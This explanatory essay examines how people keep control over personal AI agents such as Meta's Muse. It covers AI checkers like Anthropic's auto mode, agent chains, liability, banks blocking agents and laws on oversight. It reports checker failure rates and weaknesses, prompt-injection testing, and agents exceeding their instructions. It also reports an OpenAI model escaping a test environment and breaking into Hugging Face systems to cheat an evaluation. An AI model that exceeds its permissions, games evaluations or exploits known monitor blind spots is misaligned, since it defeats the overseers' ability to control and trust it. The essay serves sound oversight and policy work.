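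A log helps an owner notice what her agent has done. Meta says that Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and of every permission its owner has approved. She can also watch it use the web and take over. Reading a log of 200 actions takes as long as reviewing 200 actions, so logs are most useful once she has a reason to look, such as an unfamiliar charge. Logs may also help her take back a task she has delegated. If she has forgotten the details of her home insurance, for example, she could use a good log to find out what her agent told insurers over the past five years, which would remove one of the main obstacles to choosing a policy herself.

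How far a user can trust an agent's log depends on who writes it. A log is harder to falsify if the surrounding software records each request as the model sends it than if the model summarises its own work. But if the agent is hosted, its supplier still keeps that record. Gear Live (2026) objects that Meta runs both Muse and the security system that checks it, and also keeps the audit trail. AP2's records are stronger in this respect because the merchant signs the checkout, so at least one company other than the agent's supplier vouches for what the agent bought.

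### A second AI that checks the first

Suppliers increasingly use software to decide which actions an agent may take, so that it can work for hours unattended. Meta's version is called Sentinel. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming that its agent, Muse, will make mistakes and may be under attack. Muse runs in a sealed-off part of its cloud computer and does not receive the owner's real passwords. Everything it sends to or requests from the outside world passes through Sentinel, which Muse cannot override. According to Axios, Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or asks the owner.

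Meta tested Muse with its own staff and with security researchers, and now offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection attack that succeeds against one user. A bounty is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards fail. ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* cites a Reuters report that Meta delayed the launch after employees found ways around the safeguards, among other problems. Meta said at launch that Muse had met the company's minimum safety threshold but could still make mistakes.

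Sentinel compares actions with the owner's permissions, so it cannot correct a permission that is too broad. A Meta employee told colleagues that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default, according to The Straits Times. A system that checked Muse against its permissions would have let it read the Signal messages that appeared in those notifications.

Anthropic has published more about how its checker works and how often it fails. Auto mode first scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, for hidden instructions, and adds a warning if it finds any. Before the agent acts, a separate model checks the action against a set of rules. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files, where an attacker could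 have hidden instructions.

The check has two stages to save time. A quick filter first allows or blocks each action, erring on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, the model reviews the action again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond its instructions.

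| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the needless interruptions but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The 17% rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be well above or below it.

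When the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode passes the decision to the user. The user can then decide the hardest cases, but may not have followed any of the work that led up to them.

In Anthropic's study, hired testers refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester approved and allowed only six that a tester refused. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point over auto mode alone. But a machine with fixed rules is well suited to catching such obvious dangers. A person can add more when the danger depends on something only she knows, such as that her street floods.

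Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work may explain some of the gap.

Outside testers have tried to defeat the checker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks on it, and Anthropic used some of them to make improvements. Across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never received, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without a checker, so this result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.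 The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. Anthropic paid for Trajectory Labs' test, and OpenAI has since updated its checker.

These results all come from programming, where a command has a fairly definite effect and the checker can tell a private project from a public one. It would be harder to judge whether a householder would mind a larger excess on her insurance. A checker may also miss the same problems as the agent when both run on models from the same company, as they do in Claude Code.

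### Chains of agents

Muse can respond to a single request by starting groups of subagents, some of which may deal with other companies' agents. Tomašev and colleagues argue that, as well as dividing up the work, good delegation must transfer authority and responsibility, establish who is accountable, and make roles, limits and intentions clear.

Suppose a householder tells her agent that she lives by a river and wants insurance. Her agent asks a second one to find buildings insurance for under £450, and the second asks a third to collect the five cheapest quotes. Every agent follows its instructions, but the first never passed on the need for flood cover. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management research, the zone of indifference, for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. In a longer chain, a small misunderstanding can pass through more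 agents unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an instruction, or ask a person to confirm it, when it breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context.

In the framework, an agent's authority and the verification of its work depend on what the task requires. The agent that collects quotes does not need the power to pay. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter barriers on liability for steps that nobody can undo, such as emailing an outsider or deleting a database. If the results are easy to verify, an agent can delegate to another without trusting it. The second agent can confirm a price by opening the insurer's page, but it would have to repeat the search to learn whether the third had missed a better policy. Work that is hard to verify should go to an agent with an established record or come with expensive oversight, which may make a human worker cheaper.

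Anthropic's auto mode shows how a supplier can check tasks that one agent hands to another. The second agent receives the task where a user's request would normally appear, so everything in it seems to have the user's permission. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. When the second agent finishes, auto mode checks everything it did, in case hidden instructions on a web page took it over. If this check finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the results but does not withhold them.

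Checks are most valuable early in the chain because later agents build on earlier mistakes. In one version of Azevedo's model, an agent's chance of success is its own ability multiplied by the quality of the work it receives. If each agent is right 95% of the time when given correct work, the final result is right about 86% of the time with three agents and 77% with five.

These checks also depend on somebody having authority over the whole chain of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that follow agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation can stop or inspect any agent in the first kind of system, but has less control in the second and least in the third.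 Muse and its subagents belong to the first kind. Once Muse negotiates with an insurer's agent, Meta can still check what Muse sends, but it cannot inspect the instructions the insurer gave its agent. Accountability therefore depends on records that both sides accept, such as AP2's signed mandates, and on rules about who pays for a mistake.

### Whether relying on a checker leaves the owner in control

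An owner who relies on an AI checker has delegated the review as well as the task. This could still meet the standard of meaningful human control if the checker responds to her reasons and somebody understands it well enough to answer for what it allows. Claude Code's users have some basis for this kind of control because they can tell the checker which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to permit. An organisation can also add actions that the checker must never allow, even if a user requests them. A firm that carefully writes these rules controls its agents much as a broker controls trading by setting limits.

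However, a trading limit is easier to predict than an AI checker. Anyone can work out whether an order would exceed £1 million, but even the engineers who built the checker cannot be sure how it will interpret a vague request. The checker's most common known mistake is to assume permission that the user did not give, which means it fails to respond to the very reasons that matter. Fixed limits and AI checkers work best together, because a fixed limit such as a single-use card can cap the loss from a purchase that the checker should have stopped.

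The owner also needs to know how well the checker works, but she can learn little about this alone. In the invented example, an average of 0.56 harmful actions got past the flags and the reviewer each day, out of about 200 actions in total. If she inspected ten completed actions at random each week, she would have about a 3% chance that week of finding a harmful one. A supplier with millions of users, or outside researchers with access to its records, could measure the rate accurately. Without such figures, she has to take the supplier's word that the checker works, and she has less control than the settings screen suggests.

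A checker can also mask an agent's mistakes by stopping them before the owner learns of them. Showing her the blocked actions would help. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. An owner who saw that figure would know that the agent still needed checking, even if nothing had gone wrong. But seeing what was blocked would not keep her in practice at the task itself, and a checker that works well gives her fewer occasions to practise.

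### Whether owners will leave the checks on

Competition pushes firms hardest to drop the checks that take up people's time. In the invented example, a firm that stops reviewing every action saves 100 minutes per agent each day. Switching off an AI checker saves much less. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, an agent that takes 200 actions a day will meet, on average, fewer than one needless block a day, and it can usually find another way to do the job. Anthropic has also stopped charging subscribers extra for the computing that the check requires. Firms under pressure to cut human review therefore have little reason to remove the AI checker.

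Gusto's experience fits this account. Its engineers were so tired of approval prompts that they were starting to bypass the checks, and the company adopted auto mode to stop them. Auto mode is a clear improvement over no checks, but Anthropic says it is arguably a step back for someone who had been reading every prompt carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. It made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, so those who want to read every prompt now have to choose that slower method.

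An employer can prevent its staff from weakening the checks. Garner Health, for example, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees. A household has no administrator to do this, so it depends more on what the supplier permits. Muse's users can reduce how often it asks for approval on many tasks, but not on purchases. Meta could relax that rule, and would have a reason to if a rival's agent bought things without asking.

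Owners have the least reason to keep checks that protect other people. Auto mode's standard rules block actions that would affect shared systems or other people's work, but users can edit those rules. Such a check on Bird's agent would have saved the stranger's place in the Pilates class and left Bird fourth on the waiting list. An owner who wanted the place badly enough might switch the check off, unless the supplier or the law prevented it.

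## Legal duties and collective limits on delegation

A legal rule can bind an owner's competitors as well as the owner, which no setting on her own agent can do. Each of the ten travel companies could check its quotations without putting itself at a disadvantage if the other nine had to check theirs. In 2026, however, few laws dealt directly with personal agents. Most rules on human oversight protect people from decisions that organisations make about them, whereas a personal agent makes decisions for the person it serves.

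### Human oversight in European law

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as screening job applicants and assessing credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

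Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so it is partly open to Green's criticism that oversight policies require people to do what they often cannot. It also doesn't cover the householder by the river, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not home insurance. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on organisations. The travel companies don't have this exemption, but preparing quotations isn't on the high-risk list either.

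Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

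A decision covered by Article 22 stays covered if a person signs off on it only as a formality. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

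Article 22 of the GDPR may entitle the householder to a human review if an insurer's software refuses to cover her, but it probably doesn't help her if her own agent chooses a policy without flood cover. A lawyer could argue that Meta made a decision about her through Muse, but Meta would answer that she had consented. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, but not the companies that supply the means for them. Meta therefore has to protect her data, but neither she nor Meta has to make sure that she reads the policy.

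Britain kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

### British regulators and Muse

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both held talks with Meta before Muse launched in Britain on 24 November 2026. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said that Meta had made its terms fairer as a result, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. She added that the CMA now needed to examine how Muse worked in practice. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, announced in the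 regulator's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

Neither regulator required Meta to keep a person involved in any particular decision. But Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) says that an update can change a product's legal position if it reduces human oversight, even when the product's purpose stays the same. An agent that moves from explaining household spending to arranging loans might need a financial licence. The article advises businesses that work with agent suppliers to have their contracts require notice or approval for such changes, such as removing a confirmation step. Meta's British partners include Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and easyJet. If they insisted on such a clause, they could make it harder for Meta to drop its approval prompt for purchases on their sites.

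The advice to consumers gives the owner more to do. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, reports that the ICO and the CMA recommend starting with the most limited mode, checking whether a permission is for one task or ongoing, and reviewing the settings regularly. This advice is sensible, but an owner who has stopped reading her agent's prompts is unlikely to check its settings.

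The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. Its call for evidence for that guidance suggested that companies may need extra notifications and approval steps to explain what an agent is doing with personal data, even if these add friction, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). More prompts could make human approval less effective, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts. An earlier paper by the two authorities and their partner regulators put more weight on the quality of human involvement. It said that this involvement must be real in significant decisions and that businesses need clear thresholds for when an agent defers to a person, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*. The regulators presented the paper as a contribution to debate, not as policy.

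Governments elsewhere also did little in 2026 to regulate what an individual delegates. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), reports that China restricted OpenClaw in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies because of security risks. In June, US Senator Mark Warner circulated a draft AI AGENT Act that would create a register of trusted agent suppliers. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one in May, before the original took effect.

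### Who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate

According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong advice about discounted fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger about C$800.

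Holding principals responsible protects customers from companies' agents, but it can leave individuals paying for their own agents' mistakes. Douglas Wood, a media and technology lawyer, told CBS News that if someone gives Muse her card details and it overspends, the card issuer will argue that she authorised it to buy. In his view, American federal law would not cover her loss, and she could only cut the agent off.

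Some banks have written this result into their contracts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that under JPMorgan Chase's new terms, effective from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Wells Fargo introduced similar terms in November 2026 and disclaimed any duty to monitor agents.

It is unclear how far such terms would be enforceable. American law generally makes a bank refund electronic transfers that the customer did not authorise. This protection doesn't cover transfers made by someone she gave access to, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a person under this rule. The same law forbids contracts that waive a customer's rights. National Law Review advises banks to make sure they can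 act when a customer withdraws permission, for instance by replacing her login details.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should usually place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an AI agent makes a mistake, that will often be its supplier. Suppose a supplier has a million customers and its agent's mistakes cost each of them an average of £40 a year. A better checker would cost the supplier £10 million a year and halve these losses, saving £20 million. A supplier that had to pay for the mistakes would install it. If customers bear the losses instead, the supplier gains from installing it only if they notice that they are £20 a year better off and stay for that reason.

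But if suppliers paid for everything, owners would have little reason to set careful limits. The law could instead hold the owner to what her mandate permits and make the supplier pay for actions beyond it. Signed records such as AP2's would help settle disputes over what she had permitted. The householder would still bear the cost of the missing flood cover unless her mandate had required that cover.

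European product law will fill only part of the gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. They can claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as an unwanted purchase.

Liability could impose the charge described in the two-firm game, but it rewards firms for making fewer mistakes, whether people or AI catch them. A travel company whose AI checker finds more errors than its staff would have a legal reason to replace the staff, so liability can make delegation safer without keeping people in control.

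Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, although a light on the control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

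After the 2018 Uber crash, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the car's software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings.

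The employee who approves 600 quotations a day could end up in the same position. If the travel company is liable for mistakes, it might keep her in the process because her signature shifts the blame to her, even though she has no time to find errors. A fairer rule would hold a reviewer responsible only if she had the time, information and authority to make a different decision. This rule matches the tracing condition of meaningful human control, and it would give the company a reason to provide all three.

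### Duties of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and many financial advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the client's interests before their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain why suppliers of AI agents do not automatically owe this duty. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the AI agent itself cannot owe the duty. Courts are also unlikely to impose it on the supplier, because an agency relationship requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions. A legislature or regulator would have to create the duty.

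The brief would require suppliers to disclose commercial relationships that could affect an agent's choices. Suppliers could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user. They could use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to other uses. In certain high-stakes areas, such as finance, they would also need her consent before the agent acted. The duties would apply only to what the user has delegated, beginning with sectors that already have similar rules.

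Such a duty might have to address the fee that Meta plans to take on purchases through Muse, which Infobae reports merchants will pay. Suppose the fee is 2% and the householder's agent is choosing between a policy at £395 and one at £460. If both insurers pay the fee, Meta earns only £1.30 more from the more expensive policy, which is a weak reason to steer her towards it. If only the more expensive insurer pays, Meta earns £9.20 when she buys that policy and nothing when she buys the other. The fee therefore creates a much stronger conflict of interest when only some merchants pay it.

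Evidence that shopping agents steer people is still thin. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, told CBS News that customers who used Walmart's shopping agent, Sparky, filled baskets almost 40% larger than other customers' baskets. But people already planning to buy more may have been more likely to use it. Sparky also belongs to Walmart, so nobody should expect it to act as a personal agent.

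Britain tested a related remedy when it banned commissions on most new investment advice at the end of 2012. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics found that advisers then sold fewer of the products that had paid high commissions. This suggests that changing how advisers are paid can change their advice. A ban may also be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty.

Disclosure is the weakest of the brief's proposals because it depends on the owner reading and understanding it. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, since a customer can't see the better hotel her agent passed over and her loss is usually too small to sue for. So they want suppliers to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Even a perfectly enforced duty would leave an owner free to delegate everything. Of the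 four obligations, only the consent requirement directly keeps a person in the decision.

### Banks that turn agents away

In October 2026 several large American banks limited delegation by refusing to deal with outside agents. On an earnings call on 13 October, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let agents such as Muse and Instinct act inside customers' accounts. Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab confirmed similar policies three days later. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has argued that a person should approve money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Wells Fargo continued to allow agents at the customer's risk.

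The banks' security argument is substantial. As National Law Review explains, an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer. It has all her permissions and no limits of its own, and it leaves no separate record of what it did. Axios reported that some agents had apparently exceeded their instructions and some had phoned bank call centres. But Morgan Stanley, which also blocked outside agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which relays the Axios and Reuters reports, found no confirmed case in them of a customer losing money. A banking source told Reuters that access isn't necessarily unauthorised if the customer chose to share her login details.

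The banks also have a lot of money at stake. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), the average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at the average rate and $400 at 4%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. This is an upper estimate because it assumes all of those deposits would start earning 3%.

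JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. Its customers may therefore get some of the benefit of an outside agent, but on the bank's terms.

A bank would block agents if it feared either fraud or losing deposits, so the block alone doesn't reveal the motive. A better test is whether banks will accept a safer arrangement that still costs them deposits. For example, an outside agent could prepare a transfer for the customer to approve in the bank's own app. This would meet Moynihan's condition and deal with much of the security problem. Bank of America says it will keep its limits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise. The connections Schwab is developing would let agents read balances and do research, but not move money.

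Whatever the motive, the block works as a collective check because a customer can't switch it off. She can let an agent see her balance through an approved read-only connection, but she has to move the money herself. This keeps her involved in the decision and used to making transfers. If she never gets round to moving the money, she misses out on interest, which is partly why the block is profitable for the bank.

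This limit may not last if banks compete for customers who want to use agents. An online bank with few deposits to lose could allow Muse and offer 4% interest, and a customer would need to move her savings there by hand only once. American regulators privately welcomed the restrictions but have not required them. They are also reconsidering a rule on access to financial data that would help determine who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks can charge for access.

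### Identifying agents

If banks and shops could tell which agent they were dealing with and what its user had allowed, they would not have to either admit every agent or block them all. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose digital credentials that would let a business check, before accepting a request, who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. Each credential would cover one task and expire quickly, and the user could withdraw it at once. A bank could then accept a gas bill payment from an agent authorised to do nothing else.

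NIST, America's standards agency, began work on agent standards in February 2026. Warner's draft bill would direct it to develop credentials of this kind, but would not yet require suppliers to use them. Meta is developing a signal, called Poppy, to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. The ICO has suggested that organisations register each of their agents to an owner, with a defined purpose and permissions.

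Identifying agents would make it easier to assign blame, because a court today may have no record that separates what a customer did from what her agent did.

Businesses could also use the information against customers, by charging agents more or refusing to serve them because they compare prices too well. Access rules would therefore need to limit the reasons for refusing an identified agent, or identification could become another way for companies to protect their profits. Some agents would still pass as people. Someone running OpenClaw at home could have it use her browser and password, and a shop would struggle to prove that she was not the one clicking.

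### Decisions reserved to people

The broadest proposal, from Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, is that developers should build agents that leave some control with people. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), describes a scale of autonomy from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code by itself. They argue that the risks to people grow as people give up more control, and that the benefits of full autonomy do not justify the risks.

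Their case analyzes possible harms and benefits but does not measure how often harm occurs. Later events give it some support. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat in an evaluation. The evaluation tested cyberattack skills, so the incident provides little evidence of how often an agent that books restaurants would exceed its permissions.

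A ban defined by what the software can do would also miss much of the problem. It would restrict the coding agents on sale in 2026, which already write and run code, often without approval prompts. But the householder could still hand over all her insurance decisions to a much simpler agent that fills in forms and never writes code.

Governments can reserve particular decisions for people, whatever software is involved. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under a California law in force since January 2025, health insurers can use AI to process claims, but a doctor or other licensed professional must make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

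Consumers seem to favour such a rule for purchases. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. But what people say about trust may differ from how they behave in practice, as Claude Code's users have shown.

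A decision reserved for a human can also become a formality. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the refusals took about 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours, the full-time work of about thirty doctors over the same two months. Cigna disputed the article's account of its process.

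A law that reserves a decision for a person therefore needs some test of whether a person really made it. Inspectors could compare the number of decisions with the reviewers' working hours, or plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Such tests are practical for an insurer or a travel company but make little sense for a household, where the law would probably just require an approval prompt that the supplier cannot remove.

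### Keeping people able to resume

None of these rules would restore human control if nobody remembered how to make the decision. RAND's proposal to test whether organisations could return to human decision-making addresses this problem, and aviation already has a similar safeguard. Airline pilots let the autopilot do most of the flying, but regulators require them to train and pass regular checks in simulators. In 2013 the American regulator also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

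Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the navigation computer, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If other work is similar, the householder will still be able to fill in an application after five years but may not know which cover she needs, so useful practice would concentrate on judging that.

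Firms could meet such a duty by having staff handle a random sample of cases from start to finish, without seeing the agent's answer. A travel company that prepares 600 quotations a day could have staff do 2% of them this way, or 12 a day. Staff would keep some of their expertise, and the company could compare their quotations with the agent's. It would still need a plan for handling the other 588 if the agent stopped working. EU financial firms must already keep exit plans for their most important technology suppliers, though those plans can involve switching to another supplier instead of returning the work to people.

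Nobody could reasonably force households to practise buying insurance, but a well-designed notice can get them to engage. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a trial in which insurers printed last year's premium beside the new one on renewal letters. For home insurance, this led 11% to 18% more customers to switch or negotiate. This depends on the customer reading the letter, and an owner who lets Muse handle her inbox may never see it. An updated rule might require the agent to show her the comparison once a year and ask which risks matter to her before it recommends a policy.

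### Enforcement and rivals abroad

These measures depend on different enforcers, and foreign competitors could weaken some of them much more easily than others.

| Measure | Who would enforce it | What a rival abroad could do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier pays for actions beyond the mandate | Courts, consumer regulators | Sell agents from a country where victims cannot easily sue |
| Duty of loyalty | Consumer and financial regulators | Offer a cheaper agent that earns hidden commissions |
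| Limits on access to accounts | Banks, perhaps under financial rules | Little while the account stays put, but a foreign bank could attract the money |
| Agent identification | Every business the agent deals with | Make an agent that passes as a person |
| Decisions reserved to people | The regulator of each trade | Sell from outside the regulator's reach |
| Ban on fully autonomous agents | Governments, through developers | Develop them elsewhere or publish them as free software |
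| Upkeep of human skills | Licensing bodies and sector regulators | Save the cost of training and charge less |

A rule is harder to avoid if it applies where a decision takes effect. California's rule on refusing care covers the insurers the state regulates, wherever they buy their software. A ban on developing autonomous agents gives less protection, because one permissive country could supply everyone else. The GDPR and the AI Act cover foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so a supplier cannot escape them just by moving its offices. Regulators can practically enforce these laws against a large company with European customers, but they may have nobody to pursue over a free program that people run at home.

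If a rule for travel companies did not cover foreign websites, all ten firms would keep their checkers and lose business to an eleventh firm abroad. Governments that fear this may weaken or delay the rule, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. The EU postponed the main start date for Article 14 from August 2026 to December 2027. Late technical standards were a practical reason to wait, but the delay was also part of an effort to lighten the burden on European business.
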